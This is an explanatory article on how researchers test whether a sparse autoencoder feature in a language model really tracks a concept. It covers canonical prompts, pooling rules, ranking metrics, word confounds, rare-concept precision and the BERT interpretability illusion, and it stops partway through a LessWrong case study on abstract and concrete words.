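# Canonical prompts and held-out text as tests of whether a sparse autoencoder feature tracks a concept

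## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how test sentences rank features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and many features seem to match familiar concepts, such as a bridge, a country or a bug in a program. To find the feature for a particular concept, researchers often write a handful of typical sentences, called canonical prompts, along with contrast sentences that lack the concept, and look for the feature that best separates the two groups. This method is quick, but it always returns a top-ranked feature, even if no feature tracks the concept. The top feature may track only some words that the canonical prompts share, so researchers need to test it on held-out text, meaning text that played no part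 in choosing the feature.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that an SAE usually takes as input. The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

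Single neurons are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a neuron responds in unrelated contexts (polysemanticity), perhaps because the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap (superposition). SAEs are meant to recover the separate directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied them to a small one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

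The network has two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ at one token and computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned direction, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the features' own directions $d_i$, each weighted by its value:

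$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, so training favors describing each token with few features. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

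An SAE can lack features for many concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. A search may therefore be for a feature that does not exist, but the ranking will still put some other feature first.

Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features rather than on how strongly they activate. In such an SAE, a feature is fairly clearly either active or inactive. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) examined one with 16,384 features on a middle layer of Gemma-3-27B and found about 22 features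 active at the final token of a text. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold.

The size of a value is harder to interpret, because the product $w_i \cdot x$ grows with the length of $x$ as well as with how closely the two directions align. A feature can therefore score high on a token because the token's vector is long, even if the concept is only weakly present. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B and compared it with a modified SAE whose encoder depends mostly on direction. The standard SAE's features with no counterpart in the modified SAE fired 22 times more on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors than on the quarter with the shortest. On eight labelled datasets, the best single feature classified texts with an average accuracy of 0.667 in the standard SAE and 0.813 in the modified one. The standard SAE did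 better only on sentiment.

### One score per sentence

An SAE returns one number per feature per token. A 12-token sentence and a dictionary of 16,384 features give 196,608 numbers, nearly all zero. To compare sentences, a researcher has to reduce each feature's token values to one score, a step known as pooling. The common choices are the maximum, the mean, and the value at the last token.

The choice between maximum, mean and last-token activation can reverse a ranking. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. One feature fires at 10 on a single token in the middle and at 0 elsewhere, while another fires at 3 on every token. The first feature ranks higher by maximum, 10 to 3, but lower by mean, 1 to 3, and by last token, 0 to 3.

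There are arguments for each rule. Wu, Arora and colleagues took the maximum in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, because their labels applied to whole sequences while their detectors scored single tokens. *Follow the Features* (2026) takes the last token because only that position has access to the whole text. *SLAM* (2026) runs every token through the SAE and then averages the results; averaging the raw activations first would give the SAE a kind of input it wasn't trained on. None of these arguments settles which rule to use for a short test sentence, whose last token is often the full stop.

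*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how much the choice of pooling rule matters, but it used classifiers trained on the full activation vector rather than single SAE features. Over 17 concepts and three models, the best of 19 pooling rules reached an average AUROC (a measure of separation explained below) of 0.780, and the last token reached 0.764. Easy concepts shrink this average gap; the same rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. The best rule also varies with the topic. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the three common rules on corporate sustainability topics and found that the last token did best for environmental content and the maximum did best for social and governance content.

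Karne found that under max pooling, nearly any two texts appeared to share the same active SAE features. The marker that opens every text probably contributes to this. Templeton and colleagues saw several features fire strongly on it, and a maximum over all tokens would count those features as active in every text.

### Ranking the features for one concept

To find features that track the concept of broken promises, a researcher might write positive sentences such as "He promised to repay the loan and never did" and "The landlord swore the heating would work by Friday, but it stayed cold all month," and contrast sentences such as "He took out a loan and bought a van" and "The landlord painted the stairwell on Friday." The researcher runs all of them through the model and the SAE, records each feature's activation at every token, and pools those activations into one score per feature for each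 sentence. The researcher then computes how well each feature's scores separate the two groups. Contrastive ranking sorts the features by that number.

The simplest number is the difference of means, where $\bar{s}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{s}_i^{-}$ are feature $i$'s average scores on the positive and the contrast sentences:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{s}_i^{+} - \bar{s}_i^{-}$$

Cohen's d divides this difference by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

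$$d_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_{pooled}}, \qquad s_{pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{+}-1)\,v_{+} + (n_{-}-1)\,v_{-}}{n_{+}+n_{-}-2}}$$

with $n$ the number of sentences in a group and $v$ the variance of their scores. AUROC ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. It is the probability that a random positive sentence scores above a random contrast sentence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = P(s_i^{+} > s_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i^{+} = s_i^{-})$$

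A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Ties matter for SAE features, because so many sentences score exactly zero.

All three numbers express selectivity, how much more a feature fires on text with the concept than on text without it. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the concept on which the feature fires at all. Two made-up features, scored on four positive and four contrast sentences, show how far the measures can part:

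| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on positive sentences | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 3, 4 |
| Scores on contrast sentences | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Difference of means | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Cohen's d | 0.71 | 5.20 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 100% |

Feature A scores higher than feature B on difference of means, but only because of a single sentence. Feature B scores much higher on the other two measures, although it also fires weakly on half of the contrast sentences.

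Published work uses several variants. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) ranks features by Cohen's d. *SLAM* starts from the difference of means and adds a "purity" score, the fraction of sentence pairs in which the feature is more active on the positive sentence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ranks by the ratio of the two means, after removing features that fire on more than 20 percent of held-out data, because a feature that is nearly always active gives little information about any one concept.

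Another measure compares two texts instead of two groups. If $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$, the Jaccard overlap of two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number active on either:

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

If one text activates four features, another activates three, and they share two, their overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Unrelated texts also overlap, so this figure must be compared with a baseline. In Karne's data, pairs of unrelated English and Russian sentences had an average overlap of 0.13.

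The researcher then finds the passages in a large corpus that most strongly activate the top-ranked feature and names the feature after what they have in common. Often a language model reads the passages and writes the label. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the name "evaluative sentiment" to a feature whose listed top examples are sentences about a positive response (activation 17.81), a "positive outcome" (17.60) and negative implications (17.14). The accompanying explanation is narrower and lists the words "positive," "negative," "favorable" and "adverse." The examples don't show whether the feature would fire on "The film bored everyone in the room," which is evaluative but contains none of those words.

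### Why researchers write their own sentences

The most obvious reason to use generated sentences is cost. For *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 training examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, so each concept's training set cost under a cent. Annotating a corpus for broken promises would take weeks, and many concepts have no labelled corpus.

The better reason to write test sentences is control, since the writer can hold the topic, length and grammar fixed and change one thing. *Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) does this with a template for a coding request, creating the negative prompt by removing the phrase that names the objective from the positive one. Features for "python code" or for the word "write" respond to both versions, so they drop out of the ranking.

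Without contrast sentences, features for related words and concepts also rank near the top. When Templeton and colleagues fed their SAE the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at the token "Bridge", the most active feature was one for that landmark. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to names of landmarks in general. They found that filtering with several positive and negative prompts was very useful for removing such related features. But this filtering only removes features that respond to something in the contrast sentences, so a feature for a word that occurs in every positive sentence and no contrast sentence will remain. Some procedures encourage this pattern. For example, *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model for five sentences that should activate a feature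 and five that should not, with instructions to use the words of the feature's explanation in the first five and to keep the other five entirely unrelated.

### Three claims that a top rank invites

The ranking shows only that a feature fires on these sentences. This doesn't establish that the feature tracks the concept, or that the model uses the feature when it deals with the concept.

A feature that tracks a concept in general should fire only when the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity, and should fire whenever it is present, which is sensitivity. They tested specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features, and the strong activations fitted the proposed meanings well. They found sensitivity much harder to measure, but they did test some features on text well beyond the examples that had first suggested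 a meaning. One feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. These further tests replaced a narrow reading of the feature, "typos", with a more abstract one, "errors in code".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later tested sensitivity systematically in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6 percent) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model did not explain these failures. Human judges who did not know which texts were which rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate the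 feature as indistinguishable from the real activating passages, compared with 83 percent of actual activating passages. The 6 percent failure rate is modest, but it may understate the rate for the dictionary as a whole, because filters had already removed about four fifths of the sampled features, including rare ones and those that needed longer context.

Testing whether the model uses a feature means changing the feature's value and observing the effect on the output. High activation is a poor guide to that effect. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off the active features one at a time. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five with the largest effect, ranked 70th by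 activation. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but *PoolBench* reports a similar pattern across 17 concepts, where directions that detected a concept well in text often did little to make the model produce more of it.

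## Why a small set of designed sentences overstates selectivity

A feature that separates ten designed sentences perfectly may do much worse on ordinary text. It may have separated them by luck, since the researcher picked it from thousands of candidates. It may respond to words that only the positive sentences contain. It may fire by mistake on one ordinary text in a hundred, which five contrast sentences would rarely reveal. Its apparent meaning may also hold only in the kind of text the researcher examined.

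### Luck in a large dictionary

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes contrastive ranking and similar scores as the usual way to find features. Any such ranking picks the highest scorers from a long list of features, some of which score well by luck.

Suppose that a feature fires on each sentence with probability $r$, whatever the sentence is about. To separate five positive sentences from five contrast sentences perfectly, it has to fire on all of the positives and none of the others:

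$$P = r^5 (1-r)^5$$

If $r$ is one half, this probability is 1 in 1,024, and a dictionary of 16,384 such features would contain about 16 that separate the sentences perfectly. If $r$ is one tenth, the probability is about 6 in a million, and the expected number falls to 0.1. Near misses are more common:

| Share of sentences on which every feature fires | Expected features with 5 of 5 positives, 0 of 5 contrast (AUROC 1.0) | Expected features with 4 of 5 positives, 0 of 5 contrast (AUROC 0.9) |
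|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.000002 | 0.0008 |

Most researchers would accept an AUROC of 0.9, so even at a firing rate of 10 percent, some features could pass by chance. The table also treats each feature as either on or off. If activation strength counts, a feature can reach an AUROC of 1.0 while firing weakly on some contrast sentences, and the figure in the top row rises from 16 to about 40.

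Most SAE features fire much less often than that. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses SAEs that keep 32 of their 6,144 or 8,192 features active at a time, or about half a percent. In the SAE that Karne examined, 0.13 percent of features were active at the final token of a text. Max pooling raises the rate, because a feature then counts as firing on a sentence if it fires on any token in it. But if the share of active features is similar at the other tokens, the average feature's rate on 12-token sentences can't exceed 1.6 percent.

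Dense features are the exceptions, and they can top a ranking by luck. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which features of an SAE trained on the small model Pythia-70M carried information about sentiment in 4,096 movie-review sentences. The test covered the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features fired on more than half of the inputs.

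To guard against chance findings, Enkhbayar generated a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features but are made without using the sentiment labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy, with the threshold set so that at most 10 percent of discoveries should be false on average. Of the 512 features, 129 passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, since a feature can also fail because the test is too weak to detect its signal. The guarantee also depends on modelling the activations as normally distributed, which is a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero. And the method controls only for chance, so a feature for the word "dull" would rightly pass, because "dull" occurs more often in negative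 reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction with a network that has learned nothing. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. Some directions in the activations correlated with sentiment across 300 movie-review sentences at the usual 5 percent significance level.

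A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations but not the paper's other result, that a simple classifier trained on the same random activations predicted sentiment with some success on sentences it hadn't seen. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can learn which words tend to appear in positive sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing results with those from a randomized network as well as with chance.

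Testing on new sentences removes most of the features that passed by chance. Each of the 16 in the example has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating ten new sentences, so the expected number that pass again is 0.016. Guo and colleagues select features on 7,063 prompts and measure their effects on 1,755 others, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also selects features on one part of its data and evaluates them on another. But a word detector will always pass this check if the new sentences contain the same words as the old ones.

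### The sentences that canonical prompts leave out

People who write examples of a concept tend to use its most typical words, and when they write contrast sentences they tend to avoid them. The concept and the words can combine in four ways, shown here for broken promises, with verbs such as "promise" and "swear" as the typical words:

| | Typical words present | Typical words absent |
|---|---|---|
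| **Concept present** | He promised to repay the loan and never did. | She said she would be at the station at six. At nine he went home alone. |
| **Concept absent** | He promised to repay the loan and did so in March. | He took out a loan and bought a van. |

In canonical prompts, the positive sentences usually contain both the concept and the words associated with it, while the contrast sentences contain neither. If the concept is broken promises, these prompts can't distinguish a feature that fires on broken promises from one that fires on any verb of promising. Both features fire on every positive sentence and on no contrast sentence, so both have an AUROC of 1.0.

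With equal numbers of sentences in all four cells, the word detector fires on half of the positive sentences and half of the contrast sentences. If the researcher draws one of each at random, the word detector fires on the positive sentence alone in a quarter of cases and gives a tie in half of them. Its AUROC is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5, which is chance. The concept detector stays at 1.0. More generally, if a share $p$ of the positive sentences and a share $q$ of the contrast sentences contain the words, a feature that fires at a fixed strength whenever the words occur has

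$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{word} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

Canonical prompts have $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Adding a few hard negatives, such as the sentence about the loan repaid in March, lowers the score only slightly. If one contrast sentence in ten contains a verb of promising, the word detector still scores 0.95. A researcher who reads only the overall score will miss the problem, but would see it by checking the activations on the hard negatives separately.

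Hard negatives also don't reveal one kind of failure. Suppose a feature fires on broken promises, but only where the text contains a verb of promising. It does not fire on the repaid loan or the van, so it scores 1.0 on any test set without sentences like the one about the station. If all four cells contain the same number of sentences, it scores 0.75, because it misses half of the positive sentences. Such a feature does respond to the concept, but it would miss many cases in ordinary text.

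Adding more sentences from the same template doesn't help, because $p$ and $q$ stay the same. If the template "X promised to Y and never did" is used to produce 500 positive sentences, the word detector will fire on all of them. The larger sample narrows the margin of error around the detector's AUROC, but the AUROC is still 1.0. A random split fails for the same reason. If every positive sentence contains "promised" and no contrast sentence does, the same is true in both halves of any split.

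Guo and colleagues prove a related result about predicting the effect of changing an activation. Comparing prompts shows only how a model's output varies along the directions in which their activations differ. Two response functions can agree on every observed activation and still respond differently to a push in some other direction, so no score based on the observed data can tell them apart. The researchers compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can differ along at most ten independent directions, and nearly all of the typical steering change they tested lay outside those directions. In their setting, though, researchers can compute the network's sensitivity to each change directly from its internals. Someone who wants to know how a feature responds to kept promises can write sentences about them and measure the response.

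The SAE's dictionary may make the problem worse. SAEs learn features for single words such as "bridge," and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that sparse training can keep a recurring cue with little sparsity penalty while suppressing the more spread-out remainder of a behavior. If so, a search for an abstract concept will often find a feature that detects a related word well but none that reliably detects the concept.

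These sentences also contain cues other than verbs of promising. The two earlier positive examples for this concept include the phrases "and never did" and "but it stayed cold all month," while neither contrast sentence contains "never" or "but." A feature for negation or contrast could therefore rank as high as one for promising. Hard negatives in which someone keeps a promise would not reveal this problem, because they are unlikely to contain "never." Each cue needs its own two-by-two table, and a researcher has to decide which cues are plausible enough to test.

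### False positives when the concept is rare

Canonical prompts are usually half positive and half contrast, but in ordinary text most concepts are rare. This changes how often a firing feature is right. Precision is the share of the texts activating a feature that really contain the concept. With sensitivity $s$, a false positive rate $f$ (the share of texts without the concept on which the feature fires anyway) and a share $\pi$ of texts with the concept, it is

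$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set of 100 positive and 100 contrast sentences, a feature with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate would fire on about 90 positives and one contrast sentence, a precision of 99 percent. In 100,000 ordinary texts, of which one in a thousand contains the concept, the same feature would fire on 90 of the 100 texts with the concept and 999 of the 99,900 without it, a precision of 8 percent. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both cases, and so is the AUROC, which is 0.945 if the feature is treated as on or off.

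Five contrast sentences are too few to establish even that a feature's false positive rate is as low as 1 percent. A feature with that rate has a 95 percent chance of not firing on any of the five, but a feature that fires on 45 percent of texts without the concept still has a 5 percent chance of the same result. For precision to reach 50 percent in the example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09 percent. To establish that with 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need more than 3,000 contrast texts with no firings.

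This calculation makes it more important to include hard negatives. A word detector fires on every text that contains the word, and people mention promises much more often than they report broken ones, so it produces many false positives. If a researcher tests it only on negative sentences without verbs of promising, the measured false positive rate will be zero, whatever the rate is in a corpus.

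Low precision matters less for some uses. A filter that passes 1,089 of 100,000 texts to a human reader still saves a great deal of work. If the false positives come from weak activations, raising the threshold may remove most of them, though it would also lower sensitivity somewhat. But 8 percent precision doesn't support the claim that the feature stands for the concept.

### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

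A researcher who uses real text instead of designed sentences can still find a meaning that holds in only one corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied single neurons rather than SAE features, but they inferred a neuron's meaning from the texts that activate it most, as researchers now do for SAE features. They represented each sentence by the final layer's vector at the marker BERT places before it. This vector has 768 numbers, each of which is one neuron's activation.

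They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the unmodified model. One corpus was a random sample of 203,736 entries from Wikipedia. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. Among 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new stadium for Everton. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these last three corpora would have suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the other two would have contradicted it.

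To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or one of 33 random directions in the activation space, and 29 sets held random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
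|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, in that two people could see them and random sentences rarely had them. But they varied across the four corpora, and each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions usually produced patterns too, just as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

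Bolukbasi and colleagues give a partly geometric explanation. Sentences from the four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could distinguish them by corpus with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus and may be unrelated. In 38 percent of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations overlapped, so it can't always be that one corpus contains the neuron's true concept and the others activate it only weakly.

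The separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For that, the researchers point out that BERT places similar sentences close together. The far end of almost any direction may then reach into a cluster of similar sentences, such as questions about songs, and those fill the top ten. They distinguish three ways in which the activation space can represent a concept:

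- A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a certain direction, from any starting point.
- A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction of its own.

Top-activating sentences can look equally coherent in all three cases, but only a global concept would justify a general label for a neuron.

To test the role of clusters, the researchers measured how closely the similarities among a direction's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not in either Wikipedia corpus. This supports some role for clusters, but values this small are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the patterns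 come primarily from them.

A few unusual sentences also fill many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the most distant 1 percent of sentences supplied 48 percent of all top-ten places, although the different readings persisted when the researchers removed those sentences. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

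These results come from one model's sentence vectors, and SAE training looks for sparse directions, which may keep a more consistent meaning than neurons or random directions do. The paper is evidence about reading top examples, but it doesn't show how often SAE labels fail. Still, the geometric argument applies more strongly to canonical prompts, because a few sentences by one writer on one theme cover much less of the activation space than 164,246 questions from Quora.

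One response is to draw the examples from varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, and took its top-activating prompts from the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets. Each set of prompts came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

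### Top examples and the choice of metric

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that researchers should choose their datasets carefully or check several, but they think the BERT illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the inputs that activated each neuron most. Such inputs can test specificity but not sensitivity.

They illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Someone who checks only those three pictures will find that the label "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Only the other three pictures show that "animal" is wrong, because they are also of animals but don't activate the neuron. Similarly, the questions that most activated neuron 221 were all about songs, but they couldn't show whether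 other questions about songs activated it.

The BERT data suggest that both the narrow corpora and the focus on top examples contributed. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across them. For 915 common tokens, this happened in 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs within any single corpus, against 1.7 percent by chance, but in all four corpora for only 1.9 percent of pairs. Most of the patterns didn't carry over even though this analysis used the whole range of activations, so looking beyond the top examples in a single corpus would not have been enough. Still, 1.9 percent is well above the 0.5 percent expected if the patterns in the four corpora were unrelated, so some directions did keep their connection to a word across all four.

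Oikarinen and colleagues then ask which metrics can detect a wrong explanation, and propose two sanity checks. Both start from correct labels marking which inputs contain a neuron's concept. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of the positive labels, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which simulates an explanation that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases. When a metric checks only the top-activating inputs, its score never drops in the Extra Labels Test, as the pets example suggests.

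AUROC and the difference of means, two of the usual measures for ranking SAE features, fail the Missing Labels Test when the concept is rare. (The paper calls them "inverse AUC" and "mean activation difference.") For a simulated neuron that matches its concept perfectly, deleting half of the labels lowered the scores by these amounts:

| Share of inputs with the concept | AUROC | Difference of means | Correlation | F1 score |
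|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.211 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.156 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.147 | 0.334 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.147 | 0.334 |

The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. To see why AUROC hardly changes, suppose that a feature fires on all promises, that one text in a thousand contains a promise, and that half of the promises are broken. If we use the feature to detect broken promises, half of the texts it fires on are false positives. But these make up only 0.05 percent of the texts without a broken promise, so the AUROC is still 0.9997.

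Real models gave similar results. Oikarinen and colleagues tested output units from two GPT-2 models on 204,800 tokens of web text. Each unit predicts one of the 500 most common tokens. In the smaller model, deleting half of the labels lowered AUROC by more than 0.001 for only 34 percent of the units, compared with 50 percent for the difference of means, 97 percent for correlation and 99 percent for F1. Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests across all settings taken together: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the Jaccard overlap between the inputs that activate a neuron and those that contain the concept). The researchers regard passing as a minimum requirement and warn against cosine similarity, whose results became much worse when they added a constant to every activation.

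They also used units with known concepts to test how well each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for AUROC and 0.70 for the difference of means. Most of these units were output units or had been trained to detect a given concept, so the ranking may differ for features in the middle of a model.

If a researcher generates the positive texts but takes the contrast texts from an ordinary corpus, some of the contrast texts will contain the concept without being labelled for it. To address this, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity on the generated texts and precision on labelled corpus texts, then combining the two into an F1 score.

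AUROC is still a reasonable choice for a balanced set of designed sentences, since it fell by 0.166 in the test when half of the inputs contained the concept. But a better metric can't make up for sentences missing from the test set. On canonical prompts that fill only two of the four cells, an on-off detector for verbs of promising gets the same scores as a detector for broken promises, with an F1 of 1.0 and a correlation of 1.0 with the concept.

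## Abstract and concrete words, from templates to Wikipedia sentences

Two series of posts on the forum LessWrong show how a claim about features can change when the test text changes. In one, CharlesL, an independent researcher, claimed that a small language model uses largely separate features for abstract and concrete things, and then tested this with new templates, single words and sentences from Wikipedia. In the other, another author compared texts that express the same content in different forms. Both studies are small and unreviewed. The first uses ten words per category and the second uses short texts written with the help of a language model, so neither can establish much about language models in general. But their methods are simple enough to check step by step.

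### Where the claim came from

In *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy?*, CharlesL looked for a difference between politically controversial topics and others in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The 20 prompts all had the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete. At the last token, the activations were very similar for every pair of prompts, probably because the prompts shared the same form. After CharlesL subtracted the average activation, groups appeared in the last layer, but they seemed to separate social abstractions from physical things rather than controversial topics from neutral ones. Subtracting the average always leaves the activations for some pairs of prompts pointing in opposing directions, so some division was inevitable.

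In the next post, CharlesL moved to SAE features in Google's 270-million-parameter model, Gemma 3 270M. The SAE had about 16,000 features at layer 15 and came from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models. To reduce the influence of "is", CharlesL wrote a longer template for each category, such as "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" for abstract terms and "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is" for concrete ones. The features active for abstract and concrete terms had a Jaccard overlap (the fraction of all active features that were active for both) of only 0.102.

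These templates introduced a new confound. A feature for debates would fire on the abstract prompts but not on the concrete ones, whatever words filled the gap. CharlesL acknowledged that the separation might come from the templates' wording, and a reader suggested the three further tests.

### Five frames and the bare words

All three tests reused the 20 original terms. The abstract ones included immigration policy, censorship, governance, privacy, inequality, justice and bioethics. The concrete ones included limestone, granite, volcano, blood, atmosphere, bridge and trunk. CharlesL put each term into five frames, making 100 prompts:

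- the category-specific template, with the concrete version now reading "One of the components of limestone is"
- "Limestone is"
- "Describe limestone:"
- "Tell me about limestone"
- "The concept of limestone"

The last four frames are the same for both categories, so a feature that responds only to the frame can no longer separate them. CharlesL then ran each term without a frame, and finally took about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing the terms.

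| Text | Token at which features were read | Jaccard overlap of abstract and concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Category-specific template | Last token | 0.059 |
| The four shared frames | Last token | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Mean over all five frames | Last token | 0.169 |
| Bare words | The word itself | 0.154 (interval 0.113 to 0.170) |
| Wikipedia sentences | The target word | 0.325 (interval 0.264 to 0.315) |

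The mean overlap of 0.169 includes the original template. The other four frames average about 0.20, more than three times the overlap under the original template. CharlesL concludes that the template amplified the separation but didn't create it. The result for bare words, which have no template, supports this.

It is harder to judge whether 0.20 is low. CharlesL compares it with the overlap of 0.28 to 0.29 that the earlier post found for positive versus negative and animate versus inanimate prompts. But the abstract and concrete terms also differ in topic, and any two lists on different topics may share few features. Many of the abstract terms come from politics and public policy, and several of the concrete ones come from geology. A better baseline would be the overlap between two lists of concrete words on different topics, such as minerals and kitchen tools. If that overlap were also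 about 0.20, the abstract versus concrete result would show only that different topics activate different features.

The study's terms mostly fill two cells of this table, in which the words in the other two cells are added examples:

| | Politics and society | Physical world |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | censorship, governance, inequality | velocity, symmetry |
| **Concrete** | passport, ballot box | limestone, granite, blood |

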